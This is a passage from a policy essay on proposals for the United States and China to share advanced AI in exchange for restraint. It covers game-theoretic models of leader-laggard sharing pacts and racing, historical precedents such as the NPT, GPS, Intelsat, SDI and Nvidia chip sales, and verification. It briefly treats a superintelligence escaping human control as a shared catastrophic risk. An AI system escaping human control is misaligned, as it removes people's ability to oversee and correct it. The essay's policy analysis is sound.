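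Other countries can currently choose between American and Chinese suppliers. If both offered the same system on the same terms, those countries would lose much of their bargaining power.

Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India, OpenAI's second-largest market, could lead in demanding better terms. They think it might bargain for frontier models and the means to build its own. The second demand would be hard to meet, because the rivals' agreement depends on few countries being able to build transformative AI.

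Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have more direct influence than other outsiders because they are essential to the supply of chips. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* expects them to bargain over exemptions, security guarantees and access to technology, and criticises Plan A for assuming that worldwide participation would be "surprisingly easy".

The rivals would also need other countries' help to maintain the agreement. Rendall and colleagues warn that as algorithms improve, more actors will be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A country that gets nothing from the agreement has little reason to stop them from doing so on its territory.

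The more open designs offer the best reply. According to the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, publishing algorithms and slowing the frontier would let companies in many countries catch up. This would mainly help countries with plenty of chips and engineers, so the poorest would still depend on being given access and a share of the profits. A private arrangement between the United States and China would give other countries even less.

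### One shared failure

If both states rely on the same AI, a hidden flaw could disable both at once. Suppose any system has a 1 per cent chance of failing seriously in a given year. If the two states have independent systems, the chance that both fail in the same year is:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

That is one in 10,000, compared with one in 100 for a shared system. But two systems also provide two opportunities for something to go wrong. The chance that at least one of them fails is:

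1 − 0.99² ≈ 0.02

This is twice the risk with a single system. Separate systems are therefore better when one can replace or contain the other, such as when a fault shuts down the software that runs a power grid. A single system is better when any failure would be a disaster for everyone, as it might be if a superintelligence escaped human control. Rendall and colleagues describe a similar danger, the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer decides what happens to all the others.

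The calculation exaggerates the difference because rival systems are not fully independent. American and Chinese companies use similar methods and sometimes train on each other's outputs, so their models probably share some flaws already. A shared system might also have fewer flaws if researchers from both countries could examine it. However, a long period without trouble could make both governments complacent about a system that neither could easily replace. Each would also have to trust a system that its rival had helped to build.

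### Stronger authoritarian control

Authoritarian governments have needed human enforcers to watch and repress their citizens, which has limited how far they could go. Anthropic fears that advanced AI will remove this limit. If China received a better system than it could build, its security services might use it for surveillance and repression. But China already has models close to the frontier, so refusing to share would probably limit such use only slightly.

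The measures needed to enforce an agreement could also increase the power of governments. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that critics of Plan A often compared its tracking of AI chips to a "global panopticon". The essay rejects the comparison because the tracking is meant to show both countries where the chips are. *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* concedes that the plan would give governments a larger role in AI than they have now, which is a real disadvantage if they use it badly. It adds that the plan relies on markets where it can, for example through tradable permits.

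A participant in the discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that for any plan that limits the power of the governments running it, there is a similar plan without those limits, which the governments would prefer. The US and Chinese governments could keep the parts of a deal that protect them from each other and drop the privacy rules that protect their citizens.

A defender of Plan A replies that several governments sharing control of AI, some of them democratic, would be much less dangerous than a single global dictator. Katzke and Futerman's warning about the winner of a race supports this, because a state that won alone would face no outside check. But sharing control does not solve the problem for people living under either government. Each rival would insist on rules that stop the other from cheating, but would gain little by insisting on privacy for the other's citizens.

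## A model of when the leader shares and the laggard abstains

No court can make rival states keep a bargain over AI, so the bargain lasts only while each state gains more by keeping it than by breaking it. In *The IAEA Solution*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Stafford and Trager (2022) worked out when that condition holds. In their model, a leading state shares some of its discoveries with a laggard that has stopped its own research. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency because the idea comes from the nuclear non-proliferation bargain.

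### The moves

Two states play a game over infinitely many periods. Each has a stock of AI knowledge, counted in discoveries, with A₁ for the leader and A₂ for the laggard. The gap between them is G = A₁ − A₂, and the leader starts at least one discovery ahead. A state obtains transformative AI when its knowledge reaches some higher threshold, which neither state knows until one of them reaches it.

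Each period has five steps:

1. Each state either does research (R = 1) or does not (R = 0).
2. A state that does research makes one discovery (X = 1) with probability ν, and otherwise makes none.
3. The same state may also cause a failure (F = 1), with probability φ. A failure is an accident, a misuse or some other harm that spills over to both states.
4. Both states learn whether either has reached transformative AI. Each discovery that extends the frontier has probability θ of being the decisive one. If it is, nobody has any further moves.
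5. Otherwise, the state that is ahead chooses how many discoveries, T, to give to the other, from none to the whole gap.

Shared discoveries carry no risk of failure, because the leader has already tried them out.

### The payoffs

The two states split the benefit of any discovery they both have, while the leader gets the full benefit of those it alone has. Research costs 1 per period. Before transformative AI arrives, the payoffs in each period are:

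leader: α × A₂/2 + α × (A₁ − A₂) − R₁ − λ(F₁ + F₂)

laggard: α × A₂/2 − R₂ − λ(F₁ + F₂)

The first state to reach transformative AI gains τ in every later period, and the other loses κ. Both keep the benefits of their earlier discoveries. The table gives the values in the paper's main example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| α | Benefit of one discovery per period | 0.9 |
| ν | Chance that a period's research produces a discovery | 0.4 |
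| θ | Chance that a frontier discovery brings transformative AI | 0.1 |
| λφ | Loss from a failure (λ) times its probability (φ) | 0.25 |
| τ | Winner's gain per period | 1 |
| κ | Loser's cost per period | 4 |
| δ | Present value of one unit received a period later | 0.95 |

Suppose the leader has five discoveries and the laggard has three. The laggard gets 3 × 0.45 = 1.35 per period. The leader gets the same 1.35, plus 2 × 0.9 for the two discoveries only it has, or 3.15 in total.

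If both do research, each should expect to lose 0.5 per period to failures. If only the leader does, each loses 0.25. After research costs, the position is:

| | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of knowledge | 3.15 | 1.35 |
| Net payoff if both do research | 1.65 | −0.15 |
| Net payoff if only the leader does | 1.90 | 1.10 |

### The pact

Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader has five discoveries and the laggard has three, they move to six and four, and each gains 0.45 per period. But after the discovery that brings transformative AI, the leader shares nothing.

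If the leader ever fails to share after a discovery, or the laggard ever does research, both states abandon the pact for good and race each other. Game theorists call this permanent punishment a grim trigger. The race may be perpetual, with both states doing research until one wins, or limited, with a state dropping out once it is too far behind.

### When both sides keep to it

In what Stafford and Trager call the "Hopeless Laggard" effect, a deal is easiest when the laggard has no chance of winning. They prove that this effect holds only when the benefit of each discovery, α, is below a certain level. A distant laggard may then drop out without being offered anything, or the leader may keep sharing because it fears the failures that the laggard's research would cause.

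In the main example, α is too high for either. To a laggard with no hope of winning, one more discovery is worth 0.45 in every later period, or 0.45 × 0.95/0.05 = 8.55 today. A period of research has a 0.4 chance of producing a discovery, so its expected value is 3.42. This exceeds the 1.25 the laggard loses by doing the research, including its own expected failures, so it never drops out, however far behind it is.

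The laggard would still prefer the pact. The leader makes and shares a discovery with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 per period, which is worth 3.08 to the laggard and requires no research from it. The laggard's own research is worth only 3.42 − 1.25 = 2.17.

The main risk is that the leader will break the pact. In a race, the laggard makes discoveries by itself about as fast as it used to receive them. A leader that breaks the pact therefore ends up, on average, with one more discovery to itself, worth 0.45 per period, but it also loses an extra 0.25 per period from the laggard's failures. If it doesn't fear losing the race, it gains 0.20 per period by cheating.

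However, the leader will keep sharing if the laggard is close enough to give it even a few per cent chance of losing the race. The leader's chance of reaching transformative AI in any period is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, so with discounting, the total gain from cheating is about 2.3. If it lost the race, the leader would lose the prize of 1 and suffer a penalty of 4 in every later period, a total loss of 100 when valued at the time of losing.

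But a laggard that is very close to the leader would rather try to win. In the example, both states keep the pact when the gap is 2. The laggard defects when the gap is 1, and the leader defects when it is 3 or more. This is the "Goldilocks" effect, in which a deal is possible only if the gap is neither too small nor too large.

Stafford and Trager give four conditions that together produce the effect: discoveries come often enough, the benefit of each lies in a middle range, any single discovery is unlikely to bring transformative AI, and the stakes of winning, τ + κ, are high. They derived this result partly by numerical computation. For some other parameter values, the workable range includes more than one gap, and if α is too high, no gap works.

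### Why higher stakes can help

When the loser's cost κ falls from 4 to 1 and everything else stays the same, the deal becomes impossible. The laggard would now accept it at any gap, since it has less to lose by letting the leader win. But the leader also has less to fear from a race, so it no longer shares at any gap.

Higher stakes make the laggard more tempted to race when it is close behind, but a large enough gap always makes it accept. Higher stakes also keep the leader worried enough to share at larger gaps. Once the stakes are high enough, there are gaps at which the leader will share and the laggard will accept.

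This result assumes that the states can only do research, share or refrain. A real leader that feared losing might instead use sabotage or force. Stafford and Trager leave both for future work.

### Why cash payments can fail

The leader could pay the laggard to stay out of the race, but this creates a commitment problem because the leader cannot credibly promise to keep paying. If the leader shares no knowledge, the gap widens with every discovery and the laggard's threat to race weakens, so the most the leader is willing to pay keeps falling.

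If the laggard would drop out anyway once the gap grew large enough, the leader could stop paying at that point without starting a race. The laggard can foresee this, so it would resume research just before the gap became that large. The leader can foresee that too and would stop paying one step earlier. The same reasoning applies at each smaller gap, until no deal is possible even at the start. A single large payment does not solve the problem, because the laggard could take the money and then race.

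Sharing knowledge avoids this because the gap stays the same. The laggard can resume the race in the fiftieth period from as good a position as in the first, so the leader always has the same reason to keep sharing.

Cash works in some cases, including some where sharing does not. If discoveries are rare, the payments may last so long that the laggard does not want to cheat. Sharing has the clearest advantage when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off.

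### Cheating that the other side cannot see

So far each state has known everything the other does. Two extensions of the model remove this assumption, for one side at a time.

In the first version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret while still receiving discoveries from the leader. It cannot make wide use of its secret discoveries without revealing them, and any failure it causes exposes the cheating and ends the pact. For some parameter values, the laggard would gain by cheating, so the leader expects it to cheat and never starts sharing. For other values, the laggard stays honest although nobody is checking, usually because transformative AI is many periods away or because failures are frequent or damaging. In some cases it would not do research even if it were certain not to be caught, since it receives the leader's discoveries either way and its own research costs money.

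In the second extension, the laggard cannot see whether the leader has discovered anything, so it cannot demand one old discovery for each new one. Instead, the leader shares one discovery every K periods. This schedule can fail through bad luck. Suppose the leader is two discoveries ahead and shares one every second period. If ν is 0.4, the chance that it discovers nothing in six periods is 0.6⁶, or about 5 per cent. It would then have nothing to give when the third transfer was due. The laggard could not tell this from cheating, so the pact would collapse even though nobody had broken it. This version is still stable for some parameter values.

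Neither extension makes both sides blind at once, which is closer to the position of two rival intelligence services.

### What the model leaves out

The pact is an asymmetric restriction. The leader goes on to build transformative AI, and the laggard knowingly accepts a loss of 4 in every period after that, with a present value of 80 when the losses begin. The laggard signs because it would probably have lost the race anyway. The model does not cover any promises the winner might make about how it will use its power.

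In the model, the leader shares knowledge, such as designs and methods, whereas most of the proposals described earlier offer hosted access. Stafford and Trager mention access through an interface as another way to compensate the laggard, but do not model it. It would probably work much like cash in their model. The laggard would learn little about how to build the system, the gap would widen, and the leader could one day cut the laggard off without fear. A recipient of hosted access would need another way to preserve its threat, such as also receiving the methods behind older models.

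The pact holds only as long as the laggard could start building again, which conflicts with withholding skill at AI research from the shared AI. The model also assumes that a laggard can return to research after many idle periods and be as productive as before. A country whose best researchers had moved to other work would find that hard.

The model assumes that knowledge comes in equal units, each building on the one before. Real advances differ in importance, and nobody knows whether an American lead of several months amounts to one discovery or five. The paper suggests that the leader could share all research completed before a certain date, or release named milestones on a schedule. Either rule would be easier to write into a treaty than a count of discoveries, though the size of the gap would still be uncertain.

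The main example also assumes either a slow race or impatient governments. Transformative AI has a 4 per cent chance of arriving in each period, so it takes 25 periods on average. If a period is a year, that is much slower than many forecasters now expect. If a period is a month, the discount factor of 0.95 means that governments value a benefit a year away at only 54 per cent of its worth today. A faster race between more patient governments might have a different workable gap, or none.

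### Binding the leader too

In a symmetric version, the leader would also have to stop short of transformative AI. It would give up τ, so it would need a reason to prefer that nobody wins. The original model contains no such reason, because failures come from ordinary research and transformative AI itself only benefits the winner.

One could add a chance q that transformative AI causes a disaster costing each state C per period, and otherwise gives the winner τ. A leader that was certain to win would then prefer a mutual stop if:

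q × C > (1 − q) × τ

With q at 15 per cent, C must be more than about 5.7 times τ. The states would also have to decide where to stop, and they could not plan to stop just before the decisive discovery because nobody in the model knows which one it will be. Secrecy would also matter more. Under the original pact, a leader that hides its progress does little harm to a laggard that has already conceded the race, but under a symmetric pact that leader could be preparing to break out.

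Several later models bind both sides but do not include sharing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between pausing and racing to superintelligence, with racing carrying a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If both governments consider a catastrophe bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. If they fear it less, either the outcome depends on trust or both race, especially when they are nearly level. Under some conditions, the leader pauses and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. An offer of a shared system, which the model does not include, might persuade the laggard to stop in that case. Two of the paper's seven writers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

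Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, replace the choice between racing and pausing with a choice of speed. Their players are two firms, though they think the results might apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, where 1 is the fastest that AI can advance. Disaster becomes possible whenever the better of the two AI systems is ahead of safety research. Let a be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, b the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and h a measure of the danger of racing. Two firms that start level with safety research can hold to its pace only if:

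h ≥ (1 − g) × (a − b)

A race also remains stable as long as h is no higher than (1 − g) × a. With a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, the firms race if h is below 0.5, and racing stops being stable if h is above 1. Between those values, either outcome can last, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

In this model, the leader gives up its lead by slowing to the speed of safety research while its rival catches up at full speed. The two then advance together. The original pact, by contrast, protects the leader's lead. In one example, a leader that slows while its rival keeps racing does about 1.5 per cent worse than if it had raced from the start, so it slows only if it expects its rival to do the same after catching up. If AI is already too far ahead of safety research, the leader never slows.

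Hidden progress makes such restraint harder to sustain. A firm that races unseen for a time L gains a lead of (1 − g) × L. If g is 0.5 and L is six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed work. In the middle range of danger, restraint lasts only if L is below a certain maximum.

Faster detection does not always help, however. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each side can stop for good but may suspect that its rival never will. When trust is low, both race until disaster. When trust is moderate, speeding up detection can at first make matters worse, because each side would rather wait to see the other stop than stop first. Stopping early becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.

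Other models change what the winner gains. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that rivals who split the prize from advanced AI equally have no incentive to deploy it before it is safe. But the winner would have to hand over half its gains after winning, which raises the same commitment problem as cash payments.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing laboratories that get through the most dangerous stage of AI development in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on their research compute would lengthen that stage to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 per cent. These figures depend on assumed inputs, and the 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

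If every laboratory published its findings immediately, they would slow to the same pace even without the limit. Every finding would advance all of them, so none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research. This supports the rule in Plan A that companies publish their algorithms. But Gan notes that real laboratories publish late and keep some work private. A leading state would also have to give up its whole lead, whereas under Stafford and Trager's pact it keeps its lead and eventually wins.

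## Earlier attempts to share restricted technology with rivals

In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard gives up research because the leader keeps sharing. Governments have offered comparable deals over nuclear power, satellites, missile defence and computer chips, but the recipients that were serious rivals kept developing their own technology. The useful questions about each deal are what the provider shared, what it withheld, and whether and why the recipient stopped building its own.

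### Civilian nuclear help in return for restraint

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the closest thing to the proposed bargain that states have carried out. Countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check their civilian nuclear material. In return, they can get help with reactors, fuel and training. The restriction is asymmetric because the treaty lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep their weapons and commits them only to negotiate towards disarmament.

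Most members have kept their promise. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Civilian help probably explains only a small part of this restraint. Many members never wanted a bomb, and others relied on American protection. South Korea started a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing troops. It backed down after Washington threatened to reconsider the whole relationship, including the alliance. The Belfer Center's *Report of the Task Force on Nuclear Proliferation and U.S. National Security* (2025) links a growing risk of new nuclear states to uncertainty about American security commitments.

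Civilian nuclear help can make a weapons programme easier. In 1974 India, which never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. The help may not have been the cause, since a country that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for reactors.

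Separating civilian uranium enrichment from weapons work poses a technical problem like that of separating AI research from ordinary programming. Reactor fuel is typically about 4 per cent uranium-235, while a bomb needs about 90 per cent, but enriching uranium to 4 per cent takes about two thirds of the work needed to reach 90. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid enrichment plants, so after India's 1974 nuclear test, supplier countries agreed among themselves to restrict sales of them.

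The United Arab Emirates accepted this restriction in full. In 2009 it agreed with the United States not to enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel, and it then bought four South Korean reactors. Iran insisted on enriching uranium itself. One reason it gives is that it invested in a French enrichment plant in the 1970s and received no fuel from it after the 1979 revolution.

Iran's case also shows how much such agreements depend on inspection and on the other side's reliability. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) recount in *Governing dual-use technologies* that an Iranian opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear work in 2002, before inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had found it. The agency could then report the violation to the UN Security Council but could not punish it. Years of sanctions led to a deal in 2015, under which Iran limited its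 nuclear programme in return for relief. The United States withdrew in 2018, although the agency's reports showed that Iran was still complying. Iran then gradually stopped complying as American sanctions tightened.

In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia invaded 20 years later. A state thinking of giving up transformative AI in return for promises would remember this.

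The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty differs from a US-China deal on AI because it mainly restrains weaker countries. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but neither gave up its own in return for the other's reactors. Nuclear material is also easier to track than software. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, and its inspectors check whether that much is missing. A similar check would not detect that someone had copied a model's weights, because the original stays in place.

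### Satellite navigation

The United States lets anyone use its GPS satellites free of charge. Until May 2000, however, it deliberately added errors to the civilian signal, which could put a receiver's position off by about 100 metres. American forces used a precise, encrypted signal.

Civilian GPS users soon learned to correct the errors. A receiver at a known location can calculate the signal's error and broadcast a correction to others nearby, and the US Coast Guard itself ran such a service. The errors also hindered the American military, so the United States switched them off during the 1991 Gulf War, when many of its soldiers were carrying civilian receivers.

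Russia, China and Europe still wanted their own systems despite having free access to GPS. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite of its GLONASS navigation system in 1982. Russia let the network decay in the 1990s for lack of money, then restored it to full strength in 2011, when accurate GPS had been free for more than a decade. China completed its worldwide BeiDou network in 2020. A retired Chinese officer has blamed a sudden loss of GPS for missiles going astray near Taiwan in 1996. His account is hard to confirm, but it is a common explanation for why China built BeiDou.

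Europe is the more surprising case, because most of its governments were American allies. They approved the Galileo system in 2002 over the Pentagon's objections, almost two years after the United States had stopped degrading the GPS signal. They wanted the business, but they also did not want their aircraft and power grids to depend on a foreign military. Control therefore mattered more than accuracy, since the United States could give everyone a perfect signal and still keep the ability to turn it off.

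GPS is a better precedent for hosted access to an AI than for handing over its weights, because the provider keeps the satellites. But an AI's answers can help train another AI, whereas a GPS signal does not help a recipient build a satellite. An AI's host can also cut off a single customer in seconds, while GPS is difficult to deny to one country without affecting its neighbours. A state relying on hosted AI therefore has even more reason to worry about losing access than one relying on GPS.

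### A shared satellite network

Intelsat, after which Forethought named its proposed AI project, began in 1964 as a single worldwide network of communications satellites. Its members jointly owned the network and could all use its telephone and television links. The American company Comsat managed it and at first held 61 per cent. The United States was much less willing to share the technology for building and launching satellites.

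The Soviet Union declined to join Intelsat. Votes depended largely on how much a member used the network, and there were few telephone calls between the Soviet Union and the West, so it would have had little influence. It also had its own communications satellites from 1965. In 1971 it founded a rival organisation, Intersputnik, with eight allies, and it joined Intelsat only in 1991. China joined Intelsat in 1977 but launched its own communications satellite in 1984.

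American restrictions on satellite launches pushed even friendly countries towards building their own rockets. France and West Germany needed an American rocket to launch their Symphonie satellites, and the United States agreed only on the condition that the satellites not be used commercially. This helped persuade European governments to pay for their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979.

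The hotline between Washington and Moscow suggests a compromise. From 1978 it ran over both an Intelsat link and a Soviet satellite system, so neither government had to rely entirely on the other's equipment.

A telephone network like Intelsat's becomes more useful to its members when a rival joins, because they can then call the rival. A shared AI would lack this advantage, because an AI that designs medicines or weapons does not work better for one state when another state also has it.

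### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan started the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on shooting down nuclear missiles, partly from space. The Soviet Union feared that the United States might strike first and then use the defences to block the Soviet missiles that survived. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan tried to remove this fear by offering to share the system.

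According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 11 October 1986, President Ronald Reagan was ready to sign a treaty committing the United States to share the benefits of missile defence as both countries eliminated their ballistic missiles. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, said he could not take the idea seriously. He said the United States would not even give his country oil drilling equipment, automatic machinery or "milk factories", so sharing its most advanced technology would take "a second American Revolution".

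Reagan repeated the offer the next morning. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for that session records him saying that the United States would share its research "out of our own self-interest", since a defence that everyone had would threaten nobody. This is a good argument for sharing, but it did not address Gorbachev's doubt that a future American government would keep the promise.

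Gorbachev wanted to restrict both sides equally instead. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 already banned both countries from defending their whole territory against missiles. He proposed that both stay in the treaty for ten years and confine research on space defences to the laboratory, so that neither could act behind the other's back. Reagan refused to restrict SDI this way, and the summit ended without an agreement. By the end of the month, when it was too late for a deal, Gorbachev had largely accepted Reagan's terms for further research, according to Politburo notes described by the National Security Archive, a research institute which publishes declassified documents.

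Gorbachev told Reagan that the Soviet Union's response to SDI would be "asymmetrical", meaning that it would find another way to counter the system rather than copy it. A state that turned down a shared AI might do the same, for example by investing in cyber attacks on data centres.

If Washington offered China a shared AI while refusing to sell it the best chips, China would have much the same doubt that the Soviets had about Reagan's offer to share missile defenses. But Reagan's system did not exist and might never have worked. An AI provider could hand over a finished model the day the agreement was signed, which would at least prove it was willing to share that model, though the recipient still couldn't be sure of getting the next one.

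### Locks for nuclear weapons

Sharing has been easier when the provider wanted only to make its rival's weapons safer. Permissive action links are locks that keep a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code. The United States began fitting them in the early 1960s. It let the Soviet Union know how they worked in principle but kept the detailed designs secret, since an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for the United States too.

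In a 2024 study, *Keep your enemies safer*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared American decisions about whether to share technology for securing nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and Russia. He argues that the difficulty of sharing depends largely on how complicated the technology is. A government can explain a simple lock in a speech. More advanced locks are built deep into the warhead, so sharing them takes long discussions between weapons scientists, who must trust each other and may reveal how their own weapons work.

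American and Russian scientists exchanged nuclear security techniques from 1994 to 2005. Similar exchanges with China began in 1994 but ended in 1999 amid accusations that China had stolen American warhead designs. The United States did not share with China the locks it uses to prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. After 2001, it helped Pakistan protect its arsenal with equipment and training, but did not share the locks. Pakistani officials also worried that American parts might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

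None of these recipients had to stop building anything, so the cases provide little evidence about exchanging access for restraint. They are more relevant to sharing AI safety methods, but the comparison is imperfect because, unlike a lock on a warhead, a technique that makes an AI more reliable may also make it more capable.

### Weaker chips for China

The closest current example is the sale of weakened American AI chips to China. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed the H20 for the Chinese market and limited its computing power to comply with American export rules. The US government blocked sales in April 2025, then allowed them again that summer in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the chip and discouraged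 companies from buying it.

In December 2025 Trump agreed to sell the better H200. It has about six times the performance of the H20, according to a Reuters report carried in Liberal.gr's *Η Κίνα ενέκρινε τις αγορές των τσιπ H200 της Nvidia*. It is still two generations behind Nvidia's best chips, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the terms that Washington set in January:

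- China could receive no more than half as many chips as Nvidia shipped to American customers for domestic use.
- The sales could not reduce production for American customers.
- Independent testers in the United States had to check the chips' performance and security.
- Chinese buyers had to follow American export rules, including screening requirements.
- The US government collected a 25 per cent tariff when the chips passed through the country.

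These terms limit both the quantity and the quality of what is sold, but they do not require China to give up anything. The sales therefore test whether a rival builds less when it can buy a weaker foreign product, but not whether it would promise to stop building its own.

Chinese companies wanted H200 chips much more than their government did. They ordered over two million, according to the same Reuters report, while customs officials were telling agents that the H200 could not enter the country. Beijing then conditionally approved more than 400,000 for three companies. It also considered requiring H200 buyers to purchase a set share of Chinese chips.

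Outlook Business' *China Tears Down Its Wall on Nvidia's H200 AI Chips* attributes Beijing's reluctance to its support for Huawei, the leading Chinese chipmaker, and reports that Washington's cut of the revenue increased that reluctance. Sending the chips through the United States for testing reassured the seller, but Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that it also made the buyer fear tampering.

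In late May, Nvidia had still not delivered any H200s to Chinese companies. That July, Beijing prepared to let leading companies buy a limited number, possibly under 200,000 in total, if they explained why they needed them, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) said the purchases would temporarily relieve a shortage of training chips, while self-sufficiency remained the goal. The first deliveries followed in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

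Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping these chips to China, without saying why. It had sold $2.4 billion of the H200 and related chips there in the previous quarter. According to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. The chips in Hong Kong are enough for 15 of the illustrative three-month training runs described earlier at once.

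There is no sign that the sales slowed China's own chip industry. Impacto Castex's *Nvidia cae al 34% del mercado de chips de IA en China* gives figures for the first half of 2026 from the market research company IDC. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips to China, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000. Nine of the 11 Chinese chipmakers in the survey increased their shipments. Nvidia's market share fell to 34 per cent and Huawei's reached 28 per cent, figures also reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

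These figures do not show whether unlimited sales would have held Huawei back, because they cover a period before the first H200s arrived and count weak and strong chips equally. The Chinese government kept the number of imports small, evidently because it thought too many would hurt Chinese chipmakers. A plan to make a rival dependent works only if the rival's government allows its companies to rely on the imports.

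Those companies still need foreign chips. In November, when the United States restricted their use of chips in overseas data centres, Tencent's president said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* in The Indian Express.

Chip sales are an imperfect precedent for sharing an AI. A buyer can use American chips to train its own models, so the sale helps it build transformative AI, while access to a finished model is supposed to remove the need to build it. The seller also loses control of a chip after delivery, whereas the host of a model keeps control of it.

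### What went with restraint

| Case | Shared | Withheld | Did the recipient stop building? | Likely main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Reactors, fuel and training | Weapons, and usually enrichment plants | Most members never built a bomb; North Korea left and did | Allied protection, outside pressure and inspection |
| GPS | A free civilian signal | Full accuracy until 2000, and control throughout | No | Military need and fear of being cut off |
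| Intelsat | Satellite links and part ownership | Much of the technology for building and launching satellites | No; the Soviet Union stayed out, and China and Europe built their own later | Too little control |
| Missile defence | A promise of future technology | Nothing on paper | The Soviet Union refused the offer and planned other countermeasures | Disbelief |
| Nuclear locks | The basic idea | Detailed designs | Nobody asked it to | Both sides feared accidents |
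| H20 and H200 chips | Older or weaker chips | The best chips | No | Self-sufficiency and fear of tampering |

Countries that chose not to build their own version of a restricted technology usually had a protector they were afraid of losing. South Korea could give up its pursuit of a nuclear bomb because American forces would still defend it, and the United States could pressure it by threatening to withdraw them. American protection alone didn't stop Europe from building Galileo, its own satellite navigation system. Europe risked only the expense and some American irritation, whereas South Korea could have lost its alliance by secretly building a bomb.

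The United States cannot offer China this kind of protection, because China's main fear is the United States itself. A US-China deal on AI would therefore have to rely on inspection, a secure supply and shared fear of a disaster. Inspection helped the Non-Proliferation Treaty last, though it missed some cheating. A secure supply made it easier for the Emirates to do without enrichment, but the country also had little prospect of developing the technology quickly by itself.

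Countries built their own systems when they had a military use for the technology and thought a rival might cut them off. Both conditions hold for transformative AI. China has already shown, in navigation and in chips, that it will pay for an inferior system of its own for years before the system catches up. These are only six cases, and they differed in several other ways, so they cannot show which condition mattered most. Still, no great power in these cases gave up a militarily important technology because a rival offered it a restricted version.

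The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is more encouraging, although neither side shared any technology. The United States and the Soviet Union both gave up nationwide missile defences, and the treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. Each could use satellites to look for the other's large radars and interceptor sites. This suggests that rivals find it easier to accept the same limit than to depend on each other, if they can see violations.

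### What cheap copying changes

Reactors, satellites and chips are expensive to make and eventually wear out. A country that imports reactor fuel needs more every year or two, which gives the supplier a regular chance to check that the country is keeping its promises. A country that receives a model's weights can make unlimited copies and has no need to return for more, at least until the model becomes obsolete. The provider's influence then comes mainly from future models and the chips needed to run the current one.

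Hosted access restores the provider's influence, but also the recipient's fear of being cut off. To partly address the same fear in nuclear power, the International Atomic Energy Agency has kept a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan since 2019 for countries that lose their supply for political reasons. A neutral party could similarly hold a copy of the shared model and release it if the provider cut off a recipient that had kept to the agreement. Storing the copy would cost almost nothing. However, a state that received the weights would have them permanently, whereas fuel from the reserve lasts only a limited time.

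## Checking that no state secretly builds its own

Inspectors under an AI agreement would have to count chips and work out how they had been used, whereas nuclear inspectors count material that is heavy, radioactive and difficult to make. The recipient might be training a forbidden system, and the provider might have a better model than the one it shares.

### The secret better model

Goldstein and Salib worried that a state would build a better model in secret and share a worse one. To rule this out, the recipient would need access to the provider's data centres, just as the provider needs access to the recipient's.

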